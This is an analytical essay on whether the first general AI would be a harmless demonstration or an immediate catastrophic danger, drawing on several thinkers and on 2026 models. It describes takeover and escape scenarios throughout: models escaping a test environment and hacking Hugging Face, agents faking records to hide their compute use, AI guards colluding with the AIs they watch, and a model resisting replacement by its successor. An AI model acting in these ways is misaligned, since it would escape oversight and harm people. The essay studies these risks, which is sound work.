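# Are the first general AI systems demonstrations or immediate dangers?

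## What would make a first general AI a demonstration, and what would make it dangerous at once?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Several companies are trying to build one, though people disagree about exactly what would qualify and what the first one will be like. Some expect it to resemble a test reactor, an expensive machine that proves a principle, does little else, and gives its builders time to learn before they build a bigger one. Others think the first system could do enormous damage while its builders are still finding out what they have made.

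People who build AI talk about it both as a demonstration and as a danger. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described today's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with software tools) as essentially a practice run for AGI, which he expects in 2028 or 2029, Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the rival company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A reader could agree with both men, since Hassabis was talking about systems that already exist and Hubinger about everything that may come in ten years. That leaves open what the first general system itself could do in its first weeks or months.

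A first-of-kind system is the first to reach a given level of general ability, whether or not its developer releases it or recognises what it is. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. The demonstration view is that the first general system will show what is possible but will be too weak, too costly or too controllable to cause a catastrophe. The immediate-danger view is that it could cause one during training, testing or early use. Someone may hold the second view and still expect that the first system will probably do no harm.

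### Ability, reason and opportunity

Serious harm from an AI system requires capability, motive and opportunity together. The system must be able to cause the harm. The motive can be the aim of a person who misuses the system or an unintended aim of the system's own. The opportunity is a path to the harm that the safeguards have left open.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, shows that ability, reason and opportunity don't always occur together. On ability, it is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, as Axios explained in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On reason, OpenAI's launch announcement reports a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes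 beyond the target it has permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. These are the developer's own figures from one test, and they don't cover the other source of a reason, a human attacker, who can supply the aim to a perfectly obedient model. On opportunity, the version that ordinary customers receive refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. OpenAI's case for the release therefore accepts that Astra has considerable ability and relies on limits to its reason and opportunity to do harm.

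Holders of the demonstration view need only one of the three to be missing. Those who expect a weak first system think it will lack the ability. In a way, so do those who expect an expensive one, because a system that costs too much to run cannot run in great numbers. The cost argument looks weak on current evidence. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best run on the standard set-up cost $26,098, while human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted. But the same model scored higher for under $19,000 once the foundation changed the software around it. Those who expect a controllable system think it will lack the opportunity. Hardly anyone can argue from a missing reason alone, because nobody can vouch for every user.

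Ability tends to make the other two conditions more likely, which strengthens the immediate-danger view even though it requires all three at once. A system that is good at finding flaws in other people's software is also good at finding flaws in the software meant to contain it, and an able system attracts people with bad aims. If each condition had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Suppose instead (the numbers are invented) that an able system finds an open path nine times in ten. The joint chance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 22%, nearly double. Much of the disagreement is about how able the first system will be and how much its ability raises the chance of the other two conditions.

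### When the danger could begin

Danger could begin at any of four stages. During training, a modern system already tries out actions in practice environments, often with tools, and training reinforces whatever succeeds. During testing, evaluators deliberately give it harmful tasks and may switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. During internal use, the developer uses the model on its own projects, including building the next model. OpenAI told Axios that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. At release, people outside the company get access.

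Before release, leaving aside thieves and rogue employees, nobody is in a position to misuse the system, so any reason for it to cause harm has to come from misalignment. After release, the reason can come from misuse or misalignment. A developer who decides not to release a system therefore addresses only the dangers that follow release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident belongs to the testing stage, before release.

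That incident was serious but local. People could find out what had happened, repair the damage and change their procedures. For the two views, a catastrophe is harm that nobody can undo, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Strategists say that a system has a decisive strategic advantage if it could disempower humanity if it tried. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned. Unlike an ordinary engineering test, it can't be repeated after a failure.

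Some outcomes fall between a demonstration and an immediate danger. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios quotes his warning that a genuine loss of control is entirely possible. A population of such agents might be very hard to remove even if it killed nobody.

Local accidents do not settle the dispute by themselves. Someone who holds the demonstration view can even welcome a few as a way for engineers to learn. Such accidents support the immediate-danger view only to the extent that the same faults would cause irreversible harm in a stronger system.

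### Where the two views come from

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on code-breaking with Alan Turing, set out the core argument for danger in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early (quoted on organism.earth).

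Good's machine is far more capable than the definition of general AI requires. A system that merely matches most people at most mental work does not far surpass the cleverest designer of machines, so Good's deduction does not apply to it. Getting from his argument to the immediate-danger view requires a further premise, that the first general system either can already speed up AI research a great deal, perhaps by working fast and in many copies, or is dangerous for some reason unrelated to designing its successor.

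In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a general system called OpenCog, argued against what he called the "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who pursues advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Some people influenced by the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about advanced AI, had told him they hoped his project would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

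Goertzel had found no clear written argument for this belief, so he assembled one himself from what he had heard and read. It has four steps:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift towards something with little respect for them.
3. Past a certain level of intelligence, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
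4. A hard takeoff from anything except a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first step reasonably plausible. He answered the second by saying that human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust. He had no strong view of the odds in the fourth and thought experiments with early systems would reveal what those odds depend on. His reply to the third matters most for the demonstration view. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and that progress to that level would be somewhat gradual, so people would see it coming.

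He therefore proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and developing a theory from the results. Only then would people decide whether to go on, pause, or build an AI guardian against the rest. He did not think waiting for a proof of safety was a real alternative, because a proof holds for a mathematical model of a machine, the physics behind the model may need revision, and nobody knows how to write "safe" as a precise goal.

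Of the three conditions, Goertzel denied that early systems would have the ability to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and he left open what aims they might have. He conceded the risk of misuse, and worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. This is a bigger concession than the essay acknowledges. A system strong enough to cause massive destruction in a bad person's hands is not far from strong enough to cause it alone, though a human accomplice does provide money, access to a bank account and physical labor. The two cases then differ mostly in whether the system has a reason and an opportunity to cause harm, while Goertzel's argument was about ability.

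Thirteen years later, OpenAI adopted a similar programme on a commercial scale in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and that it would release weaker versions and learn from them to minimise situations with "one shot to get it right". It called for public standards on when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release and when to withdraw one, but its list omitted internal use. The document also contains much of the danger view. OpenAI promised to act as if the risks were existential, and warned that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. In 2025 it took the continuum view further, saying it no longer thought of AGI as a single moment.

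Much depends on whether generality is a continuum. If the first general system is only a little stronger than the model before it, the earlier model's behavior is decent evidence of how the new one will behave. Some people think generality is instead a threshold, much as a computer either can run any program or cannot, and that a system just above the threshold differs in kind from one just below. If they are right, years of experience with weaker models may teach us little about the first general system.

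### Has the first one already arrived?

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, presented GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AGI. The current dispute is about Astra. At its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". Earlier in the year he had put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

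Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. In his first response, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the model looked like a genuine advance, but he expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world and said that success on a puzzle test did not prove AGI. Some days later he argued that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions because gains in areas such as programming do not show general ability, as Expansión reported in *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). The question was fair because Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, though such an incentive would not make Huang's claim false.

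The most useful evidence comes from ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test, which gives a system games it has never seen, without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can carry forward from step to step. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The most widely shared comparison was between 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, as TNW noted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is still a large improvement. ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack.

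The result counts somewhat against the threshold picture. One defender of that picture had earlier proposed testing a model's generality by explaining a new board game to it, about as complex as chess, and seeing whether it plays as well as an average human beginner. The defender said that a system that passed without a rapid surge in ability afterward would be evidence against the view, but doubted that any single test would feel convincing at the time. Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of ARC's levels, and no such surge has followed. But ARC's games are not chess, and someone who believes in a threshold can still say that Astra hasn't reached it.

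It is hard to say which system is the first general AI, partly because of how the term is defined. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. The term once had financial consequences too. A newsletter essay, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and describes an April 2026 amendment under which payments no longer depended on AGI.

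The systems are also uneven. Hassabis lists learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning among the things still missing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in practice, judged that a later Anthropic model "almost" met a modest definition of AGI: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. But he found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. By November 2026 the argument had moved on to superintelligence and was still unresolved. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

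Even if everyone agreed on a definition, two further difficulties would remain. First, the public may not have seen the first general system. Days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Second, the system may be a model combined with a harness, the software around it, rather than a model alone. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, another company's existing model, went from about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A model could in principle become general months after its release, when a customer builds better software around it, and no test before release would have caught the change.

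If Astra counts as general, then a first general system has gone on sale and no catastrophe has followed, but this only weakly supports the demonstration view. OpenAI delayed the release to add safeguards and kept the strongest cyber skills away from most users, so we can't infer from the absence of disaster which of the three conditions was missing. Astra may have had the ability to cause one, with the safeguards preventing it. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which fits poorly with the demonstration view.

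If Marcus is instead right that it does not count, the first general system is still to come, and today's models are the early systems that Goertzel wanted people to study. Marcus has called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), although he added that nobody can really align them. In that case, a system that was not yet general had already crossed OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattack. Dangerous ability in one field can arrive before generality does, so a developer that waited until it declared AGI to take its strictest precautions would be too late.

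## Could the first system be strong enough to cause a catastrophe?

A model can cross a company's threshold for cyberattack capability and still be far from able to cause irreversible harm. People who think the first general system might be able to cause such harm give different reasons. Some expect it to be far more intelligent than any human. Others think ordinary human ability would be enough if millions of copies of the system were running. Still others worry about a system that is mediocre at most things but superb at one dangerous thing.

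### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, is the best-known advocate of the claim that people must get a dangerous system's aims right on the first try. He bases this claim on several premises, some stronger than others.

Yudkowsky first argues that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after roughly a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He infers that AI in general won't level off once it has nothing more to learn from people. The example supports him for games, where a program can play millions of rounds and learn immediately who won, but feedback in most other areas is slower and less clear.

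Yudkowsky then claims that a sufficiently able system could do enormous damage with only limited access to the world. In his usual example, a system with internet access emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins that arrive. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that multiply and then kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody has built anything like this. Yudkowsky offers it as a lower bound on what a powerful mind could find, and he notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. That doubt has become less common since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. His point is fair, but predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working weapon from proteins without many failed experiments first.

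If both premises hold, there will be a first critical try. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes Yudkowsky's view that once people run such systems, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks they would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

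In his last premises, he argues that people can't simply stay below the dangerous level. Chips are widely available and methods keep improving, so he supposes that about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If a cautious leader builds only weak systems, someone else will build the dangerous ones. To prevent that, the leader would need a system powerful enough to stop all the others, which would itself be dangerous. This part of the argument is more about competition and politics than machines, and the two years and five rivals are guesses.

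These premises concern the first system above a dangerous level, not the first *general* system. Yudkowsky's examples of such systems can all do things that hardly any person can, such as build nanotechnology or treat people as manipulable machinery. In the example closest to present technology, the system breaks out onto the internet and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it has hacked. Like Good's argument, Yudkowsky's supports the immediate-danger view only if we also assume that the first general system will already have such abilities or will acquire them before anyone notices. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in ability, but the critical-try argument doesn't show that they will happen.

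Carlsmith points out that a "first critical try" need not be alarming. A sip from a bottle of water is one with respect to whether the water contains deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, after learning enough from cheaper and safer trials. He thinks the real worry about AI is that such trials won't teach enough, perhaps because systems will actively resist attempts to learn about their motives. That claim needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from there being a first critical try.

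### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage. Until AI can disempower humanity, people are safe from takeover whatever the systems want, but once it can, people's safety depends on what the systems choose. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What must happen for it to end in disaster | Prospects of avoiding it |
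|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | That one agent tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Coordination: a group of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people will probably use some AIs to hold others in check |
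| Short-term correlation: humans would lose power if a group of agents all grabbed for it within a short time, even without coordinating | All of them grab for power in that time, each for its own reasons | Harder still, because cutting the links between agents is not enough |
| Long-term correlation: the same, over a long time | All of them grab for power at some point in the longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

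People usually picture the danger as a single all-powerful system, and Carlsmith thinks this is the danger they have the best chance of preventing. They would have to spread power widely and keep improving their defences, so that no agent could beat everybody else. That becomes difficult if one agent can copy or improve itself very fast, or starts far ahead.

But other AIs would probably do much of the defending. A bank may need a superhuman AI guard to stop a superhuman hacker, and a company may need a second AI to check the work of an assistant whose reasoning nobody can follow. Although no agent could then defeat the defenses alone, the AI guards and the AIs they watch might do so together. Carlsmith thinks AI development is likely to reach this point if it continues unabated, though he lists some ways to delay it. For example, software that is not an agent can do part of the guarding,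 and people can deny the agents unmonitored channels. He expects the last measure to work on somewhat superhuman systems but doubts that it would hold against much stronger ones.

Many agents could turn against people at around the same time, even though this would hardly ever happen by pure chance. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them the same opening in the same week. One agent's visible revolt could also lead others to join, either in the hope of a share of the gains or because they expect people to crack down on all of them afterwards. The time between escapes matters because people can recover. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going, but they may not have time if the escapes are days apart.

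Because the critical try is defined by advantage, the first one need not coincide with the first general AI. If the first general system runs in only a few hundred expensive copies, in a world with decent defences, it might have none of the four advantages. The critical try could then come years later, with a model that nobody regards as a landmark. It might not involve a new model at all, since a group of agents can gain an advantage when customers put more of them in charge of networks, factories and weapons. It could also come before general AI, if a system that failed some reasonable test of generality still had a large enough advantage.

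So a harmless first general system would not show that people had passed the critical try. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when they are facing it. It may not be a single moment, because any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and each system in a series could have a slightly better chance than the last.

One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay thought its framing too narrow. The reader argued that if rising AI ability selects against meaningful human control, people could lose control first, and an AI would gain an advantage only afterwards. This seems plausible, but it describes a gradual process across a whole society. The result would be a catastrophe, though hardly one that a first system could cause in its first weeks.

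### Human-level ability in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could do it. Of ability, reason and opportunity, the essay mainly addresses ability, with some attention to opportunity.

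Karnofsky argues that training a system takes far more computation than running it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run many copies. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

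Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find ways to stop people from switching off their machines. They might rent servers through people they had paid or deceived, or fake records so that a company saw ordinary profitable work while its machines served another purpose. They could then develop weapons from a protected base. Having many companies with their own AIs wouldn't help if the AIs preferred to side with one another. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolts have them too, and that people can go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly once they think they can win.

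His figures come from a forecast of systems that might exist around 2036. For a smaller-scale example with assumed numbers, suppose training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days and running one copy takes 2 × 10¹³ operations a second.

- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hardware does about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- Dividing that by 2 × 10¹³ gives about 3.2 million copies running at once.

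Toby Ord replies in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the number of copies depends on how much computation each one needs. Since late 2024, developers have obtained much better results by letting a model do far more computation on each task, which researchers call inference scaling. The number of copies falls in proportion to the increase in computation. Ord gives the example of a hundredfold increase, which would leave 1% of the copies. If good results in the illustrative case need 1,000 times more computation per task, about 3,200 copies remain.

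Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them, or show them to world leaders, before they had transformed anything, which fits the demonstration view. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report on the same question, lists fewer copies and more expensive first systems as possibilities, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

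The calculation leaves out a good deal, and the omissions don't all favor the same answer. It assumes that every task needs 1,000 times the usual computation, but Ord himself observes that a user can devote that much to a deep mathematical problem and the usual amount to an easy one. A developer could run 1,600 slow, careful copies on half the hardware and 1.6 million ordinary copies on the other half to do routine work.

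It also treats the cost as fixed. Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero, another of DeepMind's Go programs, used a long search to find better moves than its network would choose without searching, then trained the network to choose those moves directly, and repeated the cycle. If developers can do the same with general reasoning, performance that is expensive at first will become cheap. Ord says the cost of training a GPT-4-level model had been falling about fourfold a year. If running costs fell at that rate, a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about five years.

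The first system may also lack speed. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that an escaped system of about human ability would be fatal if it could run many fast copies of itself. A commenter objected that this assumes much more than human level, because all of humanity's ability with perfect coordination "is literally a superintelligence". Early systems, the commenter wrote, might just as well think like people but fifty times slower. At that speed, 3.2 million copies would do the work of 64,000 people. The commenter also expected somebody to spend a fortune on training a human-level system long before it could run at a decent speed, which is close to Ord's point.

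How much a developer can run a model also depends on its hardware. Running a model places demands on memory that aren't included in a count of operations, and the developer also wants its machines for paying customers and the next training run. But it may own or rent many more machines than it used for training.

Finally, the sum does not show whether the copies would work towards the same goal. Carlsmith would count them as one agent only if they came from the same lineage and worked towards the same results in the world. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* similarly distinguishes a system with a purpose that persists across all its conversations from a system of "weak willed geniuses", each of which goes along with whatever its current user asks. It suggests that in the second case people could use some copies to guard against others. The essay adds that developers make a shared purpose more likely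 when they give copies a common memory, let them delegate work to one another, or train them on long projects. Developers have commercial reasons to do all three.

Ord's reply weakens Karnofsky's copying argument, which depends on an AI population comparable in size to the human one. In the illustrative example, 3.2 million copies is less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly 5 billion people of working age, even before the thousandfold cut. A first system of that kind would need a lot of time and hardware to grow enough to outnumber humans. But 3,200 expert-level copies working tirelessly could still do terrible harm in a field where a small team is enough.

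### One dangerous skill

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI progress has so far been uneven, with models superhuman in some areas and far behind people in others. If that continues, the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. For example, a model could help a malicious biologist without being able to run a company. However, the article accepts that loss of control to AI does depend on general ability.

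That concession is a reason to distinguish the danger from a system with a human accomplice from the danger of one acting alone. An accomplice can make up for a system's uneven skills, but a system acting alone has to manage every step, so one weak skill may be enough to stop it.

Hacking is a partial exception, because it can make up for other weaknesses. A system that breaks into computers can obtain machines to run on, money, and freedom from the people watching it. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a full simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert days. Karnofsky worries about hacking even in a world that deliberately runs very few AIs, because the unused computing power would be like dry tinder, a comparison he borrows from Carl Shulman. One system that hacked into enough servers could make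 a few copies of itself, recruit a few human allies, earn money and rent more machines.

High running costs also make this route harder. Ord notes that thieves who stole a model would still have to pay to run it, and a system that stole itself would have the same costs. If each copy needs 1,000 times more computation to work at full strength, the system must seize 1,000 times more hardware, which somebody is more likely to notice. It would also have to stay hidden and keep to a plan for months, and a system that is brilliant at hacking may be poor at both.

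Yudkowsky would not expect such lopsided systems to stay lopsided. He argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever makes it good at one makes it good at the other. This argument applies less clearly to hacking and long-range planning, which have less in common than driving red cars and driving blue ones.

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First* argues that an early general system might try to win even if it would probably fail, because it might expect its developer to replace it with a stronger model that has different aims. In the essay's mild example, a model urges all its users to lobby politicians against its successor, which the essay says would be a fire alarm for everybody else. A commenter doubted the premise, arguing that today's assistants pursue goals only within a single task and might help build their successors without worrying about their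 own survival. A failed attempt would be a demonstration of sorts, but it could kill many people.

### What stands between ability and catastrophe

All these arguments go from what a system can do to what it could bring about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to that step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will inevitably acquire power, so they focus on giving the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want to prevent it from giving systems power.

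A good deal of history supports their view. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. AlphaZero mastered its games in hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because they can't safely learn by crashing over and over. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that looked accurate in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. New scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, and more thinking can't speed those up. That limit is a problem for Yudkowsky's microscopic factory, which has to work without a long period of trial and error.

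Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to act as gatekeepers. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, they argue, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with a factory. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but much less so for a system that behaves well while people are watching, which would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and note that defenders can examine a system from the inside and use other AIs to help.

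They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, Karnofsky's scenario would still be possible, because his AIs can recruit allies by making them rich.

The larger gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a first system could do harm before its release, when no hospital or bank has had to decide whether to trust it. They look for safeguards in the organisations that adopt AI because they think its benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. Slow adoption would not stop a system that escaped before release, though it would limit how much of the economy was already under AI control. They answer that other defences, such as better cybersecurity, would work against an escaped system too.

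Their claim is also modest. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and leave out military AI, an obvious place to look for catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and that we could learn from research whether it is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that a gradual start does not make AI like earlier technologies. That seems correct, although it doesn't show that a sudden phase will follow.

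Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case against disaster from misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers.

There is already a precedent in hacking for systems that outperform people. Automatic tools that search software for flaws have done so for years, at a scale no human team could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. TheZvi describes in *AI #164* how Anthropic tried to give defenders a similar advantage by releasing Mythos only to selected cybersecurity firms, so that they could patch important software first.

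Such a head start may not last long. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, which is even less hopeful than Yudkowsky's estimate of two years. Hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences and may not be able to repair their systems in that time. Attacks on them could kill people, but engineers can rebuild a network, and a society can recover from a month without its power grid. A purely digital attack would therefore have to set off something worse to be irreversible.

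A deadly engineered disease is harder to undo, because nobody can recall it once it spreads, but it is also harder to produce. An attacker has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and needs practical skills that laboratory workers seldom write down. Each step gives somebody a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Screening would also obstruct the system in Yudkowsky's example, which begins by ordering synthetic DNA, unless the system could design a sequence that the screeners did not recognise.

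## Do early systems show their faults while people can still correct them?

DNA screening and software patches limit the damage a system can do, whatever its aims. People may also be able to change the system itself. If an early general system behaves badly while it is still too weak to do much harm, its developer can look for the cause, retrain it and avoid the same mistake in the next system. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety plans both rely on some version of this idea.

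Relying on early systems to reveal their faults works only if a fault shows up before the system can do something irreversible, somebody recognises it, and the repair removes the fault instead of hiding it. A repair that hides a fault can look the same from outside as one that removes it, so a long record of successful repairs is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The sordid stumble

Goertzel answers the fear of a deceptive AI with the "sordid stumble", the idea that an AI with bad aims will reveal them before it is any good at hiding them. To deceive its developers, a system has to work out what they believe and which actions would alarm them, and keep its lies consistent. An early system will presumably get some of this wrong, and its developers would then see an unpleasant blunder while they could still do something about it.

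The roboticist Rodney Brooks also expects that people will have to live with merely annoying machines long before anyone builds a malevolent one, and that they will change the designs as they go along.

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complains that Bostrom repeatedly treats what is possible as if it were likely. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Goertzel replies that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken. He asks which goals are likely in the systems people will actually build. Those systems will start from human designs, and people will use them and teach them, so they won't be a random sample of all possible minds.

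He also doubts that advanced systems will care much about preserving themselves or their goals, which is the usual reason for expecting them to hide their faults. He suggests that in a contest between AIs, a system free to build successors quite unlike itself might beat one that insisted on successors like itself. If he is right, advanced systems would have one less motive to deceive people. But a system that cares mainly about producing the most powerful successor would still have a reason to keep its developers from interfering.

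In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel adds a more hopeful claim, the Value Learning Thesis. If people teach an AGI human values through interaction and experience while its intelligence rises towards the human level, it will probably adopt those values genuinely. He doesn't claim to have proved this. Genuine adoption would be hard to confirm, because a system that had only learned which answers please its teachers would appear to do just as well. The thesis also fits today's models loosely at best, since they learn about human values mostly from text and rewards rather than through a gradual upbringing.

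### What a series of releases can teach

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* applies similar reasoning to products. When OpenAI still expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, it could only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It says it did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first held back for fear of misuse.

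OpenAI now expects a series of systems rather than a sudden jump, and it concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing a system therefore becomes part of the safety work. OpenAI remarks that people who expected a jump saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected a series saw it as a chance to learn.

Releasing a system exposes the faults that appear in ordinary use. Millions of users will try things that no test team would have thought of, and a developer will hear within days about answers that are false, rude or dangerous. But ordinary use reveals little about what a model would do with an opportunity that no ordinary user can give it, such as control over the training of its successor. And release comes too late if the damage happens in training or testing.

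OpenAI qualifies its argument more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It says lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later systems and new training methods. It accepts that some future model may be too risky to release, in which case it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or publish only the model's outputs. It also wants several layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail.

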